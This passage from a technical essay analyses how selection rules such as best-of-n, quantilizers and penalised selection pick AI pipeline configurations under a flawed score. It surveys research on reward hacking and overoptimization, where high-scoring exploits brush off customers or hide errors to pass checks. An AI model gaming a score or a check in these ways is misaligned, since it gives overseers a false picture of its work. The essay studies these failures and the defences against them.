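Suppose we rescale the score and true value to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then equals r times true value plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with true value and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Selection can move the average of the remainder by at most √χ², so any rise in the average score beyond √(1 − r²) · √χ² must come from true value.

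In the ticket example, r is 0.60 and a random draw solves 67.2 problems per 100 tickets.

| Rule | Chi-squared divergence | Expected score | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 1.50 | 80.5 | 71.6 | 78.0 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.98 | 81.8 | 71.2 | 72.2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.08 | 82.0 | 71.1 | 72.0 |
| Best-of-100 | 39.5 | 92.7 | 15.5 | 29.3 |

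The theorem guarantees an improvement for the first three rules using only averages, standard deviations and one correlation, but that correlation is hard to estimate. If the company inspects 50 random configurations, there is a 60% chance that the sample contains no exploits. In that case, score and true value match perfectly in the sample, the estimated correlation is 1, and the theorem appears to require no restraint.

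Laidlaw and colleagues also compared KL and chi-squared penalties in five tests. In the traffic test, the score was average speed and the true objective was short commuting times. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked a motorway entrance so that traffic already on the motorway moved faster. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, using the best penalty strength and the best variant of each penalty.

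| Test | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Both the KL and chi-squared penalties beat the base policy in all five tests. Chi-squared did better than KL in four of them, but the difference was large only in the robot test. Owners who can't observe true reward would also struggle to find the best penalty strength.

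Outside chatbot training, the best results came from penalizing changes in the situations a policy reaches, not just changes in its actions. In the insulin test, slightly smaller doses at each step led to blood sugar levels far outside the healthy range. Choosing a configuration is a single decision, so this distinction doesn't arise at the selection stage. If a rule limits the divergence between distributions of configurations, the distributions of their eventual effects can't diverge by more than that limit.

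### Where the error lies matters more than the distance

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares reward hacking through training, selection among outputs and prompt changes. One result is that if the score error always lies within a range of width M, the average error can change by at most M√(KL/2). For best-of-10 in the ticket example, this allows a rise of up to 84 tickets per 100, but the actual rise is 8.6. Wahi acknowledges that the bound can be loose. The bound also requires a limit on changes in behaviour, and restricting the length of a prompt edit doesn't provide one, since a single added line can change behaviour substantially.

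A small counterexample shows why we can't use distance to rank methods by risk. In it, three outputs are equally likely and all have a true value of zero, but the score wrongly gives the second output 1. Each of two methods can keep the base distribution or move to one alternative.

| Method | Alternative probabilities | KL divergence (nats) | Largest average score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.33 |
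| B | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

Method A can move about twenty times as far from the base distribution as Method B, measured by KL divergence, but it moves away from the output with the error, so its largest error is the one already present in the base distribution. Method B moves only slightly, but towards the error. Wahi shows that a method's largest possible error must be at least as great as another's if it can reach every distribution the other can, but being able to move farther doesn't by itself guarantee this.

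Wahi's second example has five outputs and two flawed scores.

| Output | Base probability | True value | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A random draw has an expected true value of 0.31. Under score A, best-of-n raises this to a peak of about 0.68 at n = 8, with a KL divergence of 1.11 nats, because the pool usually contains output c and often lacks the overrated d and e. Larger pools are more likely to include d and e. From n = 87, the expected true value is below that of a random draw, and it approaches 0.10, the true value of e, as n grows. Softmax selection similarly peaks at about 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at λ = 20. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 reaches 0.79. That value of q suits this example unusually well because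 the top fifth of the base distribution is exactly c, d and e, and c makes up 80% of it.

Score B overrates output a. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of only 0.17 nats, but it reduces expected true value from 0.31 to 0.18, and best-of-5 reduces it to about 0.03. However many draws the rule makes, its KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats and no output becomes more than twice as likely. A density ratio cap of 2 therefore permits this collapse, because the base distribution already produces a half the time.

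## Does softer selection give better results when the score is wrong?

In experiments, softer selection has tended to beat best-of-n when the pool was large and nobody had tuned n. When researchers tuned n or corrected the score, most of the advantage disappeared. These experiments tested selection among single answers or robot actions, not pipeline configurations.

### How true value rises and falls with n

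Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true value changes as n grows. Their score came from a *reward model*, a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements of so many answers would have cost too much, so they used the ratings of a larger reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as true value. This larger model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those pairs to train the scoring models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it.

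As n grew, the winner's score kept rising, but its true value rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, the gain in true value over a single draw fits

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and then used it to predict the results for pools of up to 60,000.

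The curve is a parabola in d. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak is at 4 nats, or about 147 draws, then 20 draws give 92% of the largest gain, 1,000 draws give 95%, and the gain falls to zero only at about 24 million draws. A rough choice of n is good enough on such a curve. The choice matters much more in the ticket example, where best-of-100 solves fewer than half as many problems as best-of-5.

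Gao and colleagues prove that if the score is the true value plus independent noise, and both the true value and the noise are normally distributed, expected true value always rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall. They also tried reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence. The penalty worked like stopping the training early and didn't measurably improve true value at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

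Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they found the pool size, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true value on 128 new prompts. The peak gain followed a straight line in √(ln M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, although a line in ln M fitted almost as well (0.990). Softmax selection followed the same law as best-of-n.

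Their theory gives a ceiling for any selection rule. If true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a rule with KL divergence K can gain at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, stronger selection can't raise the ceiling. But this theory predicts a plateau, not a fall. Its score is the best possible estimate of true value given the data, so the average score of whatever a rule selects equals its average true value, and raising one raises the other. For true value to fall while the score rises, the score must be too generous to the candidates it ranks highest. A softer rule can help in that case, but so can a better score.

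### Can there be more than one turning point?

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, try to show that the rise and fall is a general pattern. They replace each score with its percentile u and write r(u) for the true value at that percentile. Best-of-n then has an expected true value of

f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

Their theorem states that f either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It applies to any family of rules in which greater strength shifts probability steadily towards higher scores. In technical terms, the density of a stronger rule divided by that of a weaker one must rise with u, and so must the derivative of the log density with respect to strength. Best-of-n and softmax selection on percentiles both qualify. The theorem leaves four possible shapes as selection gets stronger:

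- True value keeps rising.
- True value rises and then falls, which they call *reward hacking*. The turning point is the *hacking threshold*.
- True value falls and then rises, which they call *reward grokking*.
- True value falls from the start.

Wahi's two flawed scores produced the second and fourth shapes.

The theorem claims to hold for any bounded, non-negative true value, which is too strong. Suppose a configuration solves customers' problems if it ranks in the top 1% or between the 60th and 90th percentiles, and otherwise solves none. The chance that best-of-n picks a configuration that works is then

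0.9ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This is 31% for one draw, 54% for three, 30% for 20 and 63% for 100, so it rises, falls and rises again. The claim does hold for best-of-n and softmax selection if r(u) itself has at most one turning point, because averaging with these densities can't add turning points. That condition is often reasonable, such as when the score is informative up to some level and misleading above it. But a company can't verify it just by seeing true value fall as n increases.

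### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues also propose a new rule, *Best-of-Poisson*. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. Averaging the best-of-n densities over the possible pool sizes gives

Σ_k (e^(−μ) μ^k / k!) · (k + 1)u^k = (μu + 1) · e^(μ(u − 1)).

This density is very close to that of softmax selection on percentiles. At the same mean percentile, its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most 0.007 nats higher. With μ = 9, the rule draws ten candidates on average, its winner has a mean percentile of 90.1, and its KL divergence is 1.32 nats. The density ratio never exceeds μ + 1, which is 10 here. In the ticket example, the rule picks an exploit 9.5% of the time, almost the same as best-of-10, so its main advantage is that μ can be any positive number, while n must be a whole number.

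Their second proposal, *HedgeTune*, sets the strength of selection using trusted judgements of true value:

1. Collect a sample of candidates that have both a score and a trusted judgement.
2. Convert the scores to percentiles.
3. Estimate how expected true value changes as selection gets slightly stronger.
4. Find the strength at which this change is zero, and round it if the parameter is n.

For best-of-n, the condition in step 4 is

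∫ r(u)(1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

Under ideal softmax selection on percentiles, the average true value of the selected candidates peaks at the λ where true value and percentile have zero covariance among those candidates. A larger λ helps while this covariance is positive, because higher-ranked selections are then better on average, and hurts once it turns negative. Soft best-of-n applies softmax selection within a finite pool, so the relevant covariance is the one within each pool, averaged over pools.

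In the ticket example, the condition for best-of-n gives n = 5.08, which rounds to the correct answer of 5. But this assumes that the sample represents exploits accurately. If the sample contains no exploits, true value appears to keep rising up to the highest scores, and HedgeTune sets no limit on n.

Khalaf and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt, and a reward model scored them. The researchers then made the score misleading: true value equalled the score for most responses but fell as the score rose among the top scorers. Best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson both showed the rise and fall in true value. When only the top 5% of scores were misleading, soft best-of-n with the best λ got about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n in pools of about 50 or more responses.

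A pool of 50 contains at least one of these misleading responses 92% of the time, and best-of-n then always picks one. The 10% gain is therefore relative to best-of-n with a large pool. A smaller n would also have avoided many of the misleading responses. In addition, the researchers set λ with full knowledge of true value.

In the second experiment, the score's errors arose in training. Khalaf and colleagues trained a small reward model on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a stronger model, whose scores they treated as the true value. In some runs, 25% of the labels were wrong. They trained each version four times and used it to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where true value rose and then fell, all three rules had a setting that avoided the fall, and soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak even when the pool was large. In some runs the score conflicted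 with true value from the start, and the best choice was λ = 0, which picks a response at random. Softer selection helped here mainly by protecting against drawing too many candidates.

### When best-of-n is already close to the best rule

How much tuning n can help depends on how often the proposer generates good candidates. Huang and colleagues measure this by comparing a selection rule with a good target policy, such as one that always picks a careful configuration. Their *coverage coefficient* C is the target policy's density ratio, averaged over what that policy picks. A large C means the proposer seldom generates the candidates that the target policy picks. They write C∞ for the largest density ratio and ε for the root-mean-square error of the score under the base distribution.

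The table shows how far each rule may fall short of the target policy, for scores between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Rule | Possible shortfall in true value | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, at best | √C · ε | 1/ε |
| Pessimistic rule | √C · ε | √C/ε |
| Best-of-n with a well-chosen n | (Cε²)^(1/3) | (C/ε)^(2/3) |
| Best-of-n, when C∞ is small | √C∞ · ε | C∞ |

If C is close to 1 and ε is 0.01, the shortfall is on the order of 0.01 for the pessimistic rule and 0.046 for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which no choice of n improves on best-of-n's slower rate. The rate is slower because n sets both the size of the pool and the strength of selection.

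Best-of-n is near-optimal when C∞ is about as small as C. Suppose a fraction p of answers is correct and the target policy draws only correct answers, in proportion to the base distribution. Every correct answer then has a density ratio of 1/p, so C and C∞ are equal. They are also equal for careful configurations in the ticket example, where both are 1/0.39, or about 2.6. That fits the earlier results, in which best-of-5 solved 74.5 problems per 100 tickets and the ideal pessimistic rule solved about 76. Best-of-n does worse when the target policy heavily favours a few rare candidates, which makes C∞ far larger than C.

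The pessimistic rule is the one described earlier, with a density ratio of max(0, (s − t)/β). In practice, it works as follows.

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, (s − t)/β) over the pool is 1.
3. Go through a second set of candidates, accepting each with probability proportional to its density ratio, and stop at the first acceptance.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, a general knowledge test. They used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, to generate 20,000 answers per question, then resampled pools from those answers. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw, first for the pessimistic rule and then for best-of-8,192.

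| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic rule did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because answers were simply right or wrong, the case where best-of-n should do well. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because they used the best β for that rule but left best-of-n at 8,192 draws. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) note in *From Curiosity to Caution* that, for most combinations of models, the pessimistic rule struggles to beat best-of-n with the best n. Block worked on both papers, which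 makes the criticism more credible.

### Soft selection of robot actions

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the model controlling the arm used camera images and a written instruction to propose up to 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress. The arm then followed the highest-scoring sequence for five steps before the next decision.

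The researchers made three faulty versions of the simulator used for scoring. One added random noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, and in the other two the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran 60 task cases ten times each and counted how often the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

On average, more candidates helped even when the simulator was wrong. Going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the flawed simulators and to 49.8% with the accurate one. Adding candidates did harm mainly in certain tasks. When the robot had to avoid people in the hardest setting and the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

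For soft selection, Khattar and colleagues kept the 75 candidates and picked each with probability proportional to exp(β × score/σ), where σ is the typical spread of the scores at a decision. They tried β values of 0.5, 2, 8 and 16. The table shows the settings they highlight for each error.

| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, top scorer | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, top scorer | Violations, soft selection |
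|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

No single β was best on both measures for every error, and Khattar and colleagues call the improvement modest. It is also uncertain, because the largest gains are only about 1.5 standard errors. With 600 episodes per setting, the difference between two completion rates has a standard error of about 2.9 points if the episodes are independent. Choosing the best of four settings on the same episodes used to measure the gains also inflates them.

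Soft selection helped little on the tasks near people, where the harm had been clearest. With β = 16, safe completion was 68%, compared with 70% for the top scorer, although violations fell from 18% to 12%.

Filtering out candidates that looked unsafe didn't solve the problem either. In a separate analysis, Khattar and colleagues rejected every movement that the simulator with noisy positions predicted to be unsafe, then chose the movement with the highest progress score from the rest. The number of unsafe movements that got through rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The filter relied on the same faulty predictions as the score, so a larger pool created more chances for an unsafe movement to be missed.

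### Correcting the score instead

Another remedy is to keep choosing the top scorer but change how the score is calculated. Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty for unusual answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, then use the network's error as the penalty, because the error is larger on unusual answers.

They trained the network on answers to GSM8K's training questions and tested it on GSM8K's test questions, on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems. Each table entry gives accuracy at the best pool size, then accuracy with 512 candidates.

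| Test | Score only | Penalty only | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The combined score beat the original one on all three tests, even with each score at its best pool size. The paper's headline improvement of 15.5% comes from comparing the combined score at its peak with the original score at 512 candidates. When both use 512 candidates, the gain on GSM8K is 9.6 percentage points.

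On the two tests unlike the training data, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. This suggests that the reward model made selection worse there, rather than just making occasional mistakes that the penalty corrected. In Yu and colleagues' examples, the penalty also favoured answers in the expected format. Making the small network more accurate tended to reduce the benefit, because the network then reproduced unusual answers too well to flag them.

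*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines several imperfect scores in a *sharpened logarithmic opinion pool* (SLOP), a weighted sum of reward scores and of the log-probabilities that different language models assign to an answer. The method sets the weights, which can be negative, using a small set of questions with known answers. One test used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures, and paired a model that was right 63.4% of the time with an artificial score of varying accuracy. When that score was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, its best weight was negative, so a high score counted against an answer.

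They calibrated the weights for four language models on 200 GSM8K questions and tested on the remaining 1,119. They could then use the combined score either to sample answers softly or to pick the highest-scoring answer. The table shows accuracy averaged over pools of 20 to 200 answers.

| Model that wrote the answers | Single draw | Best uncalibrated best-of-n | Calibrated, soft selection | Calibrated, top scorer |
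|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

After calibration, choosing the top scorer beat soft selection for all four models, though only by a tiny margin for the strongest. Soft selection gives worse results when the score is good because it sometimes passes over the best candidate. Wang and colleagues didn't test exploits that were missing from the calibration data, where a density ratio cap would matter most.

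### From answers to configurations

None of these seven papers tests a quantilizer, as Carey did in simulated control tasks, and none softens the final choice among prompts or workflows. But the formula for f(n), the Best-of-Poisson density, the HedgeTune conditions and the coverage-based guarantees apply to configurations as well as answers, as long as the draws are independent and come from a fixed base distribution.

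The pool sizes at which true value peaked don't apply to pipeline selection, because they depend on the errors of particular reward models, and a pass rate on test tickets has different errors. Several of the clearest declines involved hundreds or thousands of candidates, while AFlow tests about 20. With so few, softer selection may help little unless exploits are fairly common. In the ticket example, best-of-20 does worse than a random draw even if only 1% of candidates are exploits.

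HedgeTune is also less attractive for choosing configurations. A chatbot's owners can calibrate it once and use the result for millions of answers. A company that chooses one pipeline could instead use the trusted judgements that calibration would need to compare its leading candidates directly, then deploy the best. Calibration makes more sense if the company expects to run many searches with the same proposer and score.

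The unfamiliarity penalty also needs a new test, because an unusual pipeline may be what the search is meant to find, whereas an unusual answer to a school mathematics problem is suspect because most correct answers look alike. Calibrated weights seem easier to transfer, for example to combine the share of tickets closed with the share reopened. But a few dozen trusted configurations would determine the weights much less precisely than 200 questions with many answers each.

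Randomness also matters more when a company chooses a configuration, because it deploys only one. The experiments average over hundreds of questions or episodes, so a soft rule's unlucky picks are a small part of each result. To compare rules by running whole searches, researchers would have to repeat each search many times.

A cheaper test is possible. Researchers could draw 500 configurations from a fixed proposer, score them all, and measure the true value of each one carefully. They could then calculate the expected result of every rule without running more searches. For best-of-n, the configuration ranked i-th from the bottom is the top scorer in a random pool of n with probability

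C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(500, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind to get results for many pool sizes from one set of answers. For a fair comparison, researchers would tune n, q and λ on half of the configurations and test the rules on the other half, with tuned best-of-n and a plain random draw as the rules to beat.

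## What should the base distribution of configurations be?

The quantilizer's guarantee limits hidden cost to a multiple of the base distribution's average, so the guarantee is weak if that average is high. MIRI stresses this dependence when presenting Taylor's theorem, which assumes a base distribution and doesn't include a method for obtaining one.

### What the base has to provide

Four things matter when the options are pipeline configurations.

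- The expected hidden cost of a random draw must be low, because selection may multiply it.
- Good configurations must be common enough for selection to find them.
- Draws must be cheap and independent, because the pool bounds assume independence and owners need extra draws for inspection.
- The probabilities must not depend on the score. Otherwise the proposer has already done some of the selecting, and the caps on the density ratio don't count it.

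We can work out what "common enough" means in the ticket example. Let g be the share of careful configurations and ε the share of exploits, with ordinary configurations making up the rest. A careful configuration solves 20 more problems per 100 tickets than an ordinary one, and an exploit solves 60 fewer. If the top fraction q is large enough to contain all the careful configurations and all the exploits, the expected number of problems solved is

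60 + (20g − 60ε)/q.

Selection therefore helps only if careful configurations are more than three times as common as exploits. This condition is easily met when 39% of configurations are careful and 1% are exploits. If only 1% were careful and exploits stayed at 1%, a random draw would solve 59.6 problems and a 0.1-quantilizer 56, and no value of q would beat the random draw. So a base that rarely produces good configurations is a poor choice even if its exploits are rare.

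| Base distribution | Expected hidden cost | Good configurations | Independent draws | Free of the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed configurations | Partly known from records | None better than past work | Free, but few exist | Not if staff chose them by score |
| Small random edits to a trusted configuration | Often close to the trusted one's | Mostly small improvements | Very cheap | Yes |
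| Uniform sampling over a parameter grid | Depends on what the grid includes | Depends on what the grid includes | Very cheap | Yes, if fixed beforehand |
| Fixed language model, fixed prompt | Unknown without an audit | Widest range | Cheap | Yes, if the prompt doesn't aim at it |
| Any of these, minus rule-breakers | Lower for harms the rules cover | Usually much the same | Costs some rejected draws | Yes, if the rules don't use it |

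### Deployed configurations, small edits and grids

The most conservative option is to choose among configurations that have already run without trouble. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) applies a similar idea to training agents from logged behaviour. It discards logged actions whose estimated value falls below a chosen quantile and trains the agent to imitate the rest. The method suits cases where the logged behaviour is known to be safe but unfamiliar actions may not be. A strict cut-off leaves little data and so gives a noisy result, while a loose one keeps the agent close to the logged behaviour. A company that redeploys an old configuration unchanged avoids this noise because it trains nothing.

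A base distribution built from past configurations has the same limits as the records it comes from. Customers who were brushed off may have given up without complaining, and a configuration that was harmless under last year's refund policy may not be harmless now. If staff kept the pipelines with the highest closing rates, they have already selected the collection once using the same flawed score.

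One possible base distribution makes small random edits to a trusted configuration. If the configuration has 20 settings with five possible values each, changing one setting gives 80 neighbours, few enough for a person to inspect them all. Changing two gives another 3,040. A small edit can still have a large effect. For example, a single change could switch database access from "read" to "write". Random edits to a prompt's wording also seldom improve it much, so this base is better for refining a pipeline than for finding a new design.

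A parameter grid is easy to sample from, but equal probabilities don't reflect evidence about safety. If a grid includes three on/off permissions, seven of its eight combinations grant at least one permission. The earlier counting result, in which quantilizers tend to keep more outcomes reachable, assumed a uniform base. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result also holds whenever every option in the larger set is at least as probable as each option in the smaller one. If they are right, making the base slightly uneven won't remove this tendency.

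### A fixed language model with a fixed prompt

A language model can write kinds of pipeline that no grid contains. Its draws are independent if it is given the same prompt every time and no results from earlier draws. Sampling this way may do only slightly worse than a search that learns from its earlier attempts.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares independent draws with ShinkaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly modify earlier programs. On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, the best independent draw matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. Independent draws took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run in parallel. A variant that generated new programs from a random subset of earlier working ones matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. This variant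 doesn't use scores to choose which programs to build on, but its draws are no longer independent. The comparison includes only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so small differences are weak evidence.

Their test on agent scaffolds, which are programs that make a series of language model calls, is closer to pipeline search. The scaffolds had to solve competition mathematics problems. After ten evaluations of each selected scaffold, the estimated probability that ShinkaEvolve's was better than the one from independent sampling was 0.49, so independent sampling did not do measurably worse. All the automated searches did worse than a hand-written scaffold that samples several answers from the model and takes the most common one, which suggests that a good base distribution should include simple designs.

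The prompt matters because it determines the base distribution. ShinkaEvolve reached a known bound for packing circles in a square in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them. Three runs are too few to measure the size of the effect. Changing the space of possible answers had a clearer effect. On one problem, where lower is better, all the methods had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the problem was reformulated to cover a larger class of functions, they all reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. Owners who want better configurations may therefore gain more from widening or improving the base distribution than from selecting harder from it.

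The expert prompt also included the best known result and an instruction to beat it. Such a prompt can make the distribution depend on the score even though the model never receives any scores. This becomes a serious problem when the proposer can exploit the score.

The base distribution could still include harmful configurations, because language models learn from text that includes fiction, bad advice and accounts of people cheating on tests. Asking for the work of "a careful, honest engineer" may change the proportion of harmful configurations, but the only way to tell by how much is to inspect the configurations the model produces.

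### BayesFlow's prior over workflows

BayesFlow is a useful example because its formula names the base distribution explicitly, as whatever a language model writes in response to one fixed prompt. For a workflow with steps s₁ to s_T,

p(s₁, …, s_T) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(s_T | s₁, …, s_(T−1)).

If the model writes a given first step half the time, follows it with a given second step a fifth of the time, and follows both with a given third step a tenth of the time, that workflow has a probability of 1%. This is the probability of the exact text, so the same workflow worded differently has a separate probability.

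Yuan and colleagues set the proposer's temperature to 0, which is hard to reconcile with a method that relies on random draws. At temperature 0, a language model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so it writes the same workflow in every draw, barring small irregularities in the computation. With only one workflow in the distribution, there is nothing to select between, and every density ratio is 1. To quantilize over this prior, an owner would need to raise the temperature and use the same setting for any inspection.

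The full system also changes the base in two ways. If a workflow fails to run, the model receives the error log and writes a repaired version. That uses a little information about performance, because a workflow that doesn't run can't score well. The refiner's proposals depend much more on the score, because it draws one of the three highest-scoring workflows by softmax, with λ = 10, and has the model make one substantial edit to it.

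BayesFlow seems to need only a modest share of its proposals to come from the refiner. With 20 proposals per round, accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems was 70.4% when 5 came from the prior and 71.1% when 15 did, a difference within the variation between runs. But every setting in this comparison kept the refiner, which Yuan and colleagues report improves results. Turning it off completely would restore a fixed base but reduce accuracy somewhat.

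### Why "uniform" has no single meaning

Giving each configuration the same probability isn't neutral, even if nobody knows which ones are safe, because the result depends on what counts as one configuration. Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer draws from a list of 60 ordinary configurations, 39 careful ones and one exploit, with equal base probabilities. Then someone adds 49 rewordings of a single entry, all of which behave identically, so that the entry appears fifty times in a list of 149.

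| List | Exploit's base probability | Chance that a 0.1-quantilizer picks it | Problems solved per 100 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 entries | 1% | 10% | 72.0 |
| One careful configuration in fifty wordings | 0.7% | 6.7% | 74.6 |
| The exploit in fifty wordings | 33.6% | 100% | 0 |

The quantilizer's bound holds in every row, but it is useless in the last row because the base distribution is now bad, even though the list contains no new kinds of behaviour.

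Numerical settings have the same problem. If a pipeline can retrieve between 1 and 100 documents, an even spread over the numbers gives a 90% chance of retrieving more than 10, while an even spread on a logarithmic scale gives about 50%. Unused settings also distort the probabilities in a grid. Suppose a search step can be on or off and has one setting, with four possible values, that matters only when the step is on. A full grid has eight rows, four of which are the same pipeline with the step off, so "off" has a probability of 50%. Merging the identical rows reduces that to 20%.

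Sampling from a proposer partly avoids this difficulty, because the total probability of brush-off instructions doesn't depend on how many wordings the proposer uses for them. The distortion returns if the owners collect many samples, discard exact duplicates and treat the remaining texts as equally likely. Ideas that the model phrases in many ways then gain weight relative to those it always phrases the same way.

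Owners can group candidates by behaviour to reduce the effect of wording. They run each candidate on a fixed set of tickets, record the tools it calls and the actions it takes, and put candidates with matching records in one group. The base then assigns a probability to each group and divides it among the members. The records should exclude closing rates, or the groups will depend on the score.

Equal weights are still unsafe after grouping. If the three kinds in the ticket example become three equally likely groups, exploits rise from 1% to 33% of the base, and a 0.1-quantilizer always picks an exploit. It is better to weight each group by how often a trusted source produces it, and to use grouping mainly to remove accidental copies. Even then, two configurations that match on every test ticket may differ on the rare ticket where harm occurs.

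### Removing rule-breakers before selection

The owners can forbid some harms outright, without assigning them a probability. Before the search scores a configuration, a program can reject it if it has write access to the order database or can issue a refund above a fixed amount. If the allowed configurations have total base probability a, the filtered base gives each allowed configuration x probability p(x)/a, where p(x) is its original base probability.

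This also raises the probability of harms that the rules miss. If the rules remove half of the proposals but no exploits, the exploits' share doubles from 1% to 2%. Best-of-n over n allowed candidates can then make a harm up to n/a times as likely as under the original distribution, where a is the fraction of proposals the rules allow. The owners can keep this cap at n by drawing n candidates in total and dropping those that break a rule without replacing them. Alternatively, they can filter first and then inspect the filtered distribution.

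A quantilizer's search has to remove rule-breaking configurations before ranking the rest. Suppose 9% of proposals from the base distribution break a rule and rank highest, and the next 1% are exploits that no rule covers. If the quantilizer draws from the top tenth and redraws whenever it gets a rule-breaker, it always ends up with an exploit. If the search removes the rule-breakers first, exploits make up 1.1% of the remaining base distribution, and a draw from its top tenth picks one 11% of the time.

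Rules about permissions are easier to enforce than rules about good conduct. In BayesFlow, for example, a model repairing a workflow that failed to run is instructed to fix the cause and not to use "try-except" blocks, which catch an error so that the program can continue. Yuan and colleagues added this instruction to discourage workflows that meet the requirement to run by hiding an error. The instruction only makes such code less likely, whereas a simple program could find every try-except block and reject any workflow that contains one.

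A search can rely on such checks without using scores to guide its proposals. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly modifies a coding agent and applies validity gates to the new versions. In one experiment, ten rounds produced six accepted versions, and the researchers measured benchmark scores afterwards without feeding them back. But each version builds on earlier ones, so the versions are not independent draws from a fixed base distribution.

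### How many clean inspections are enough?

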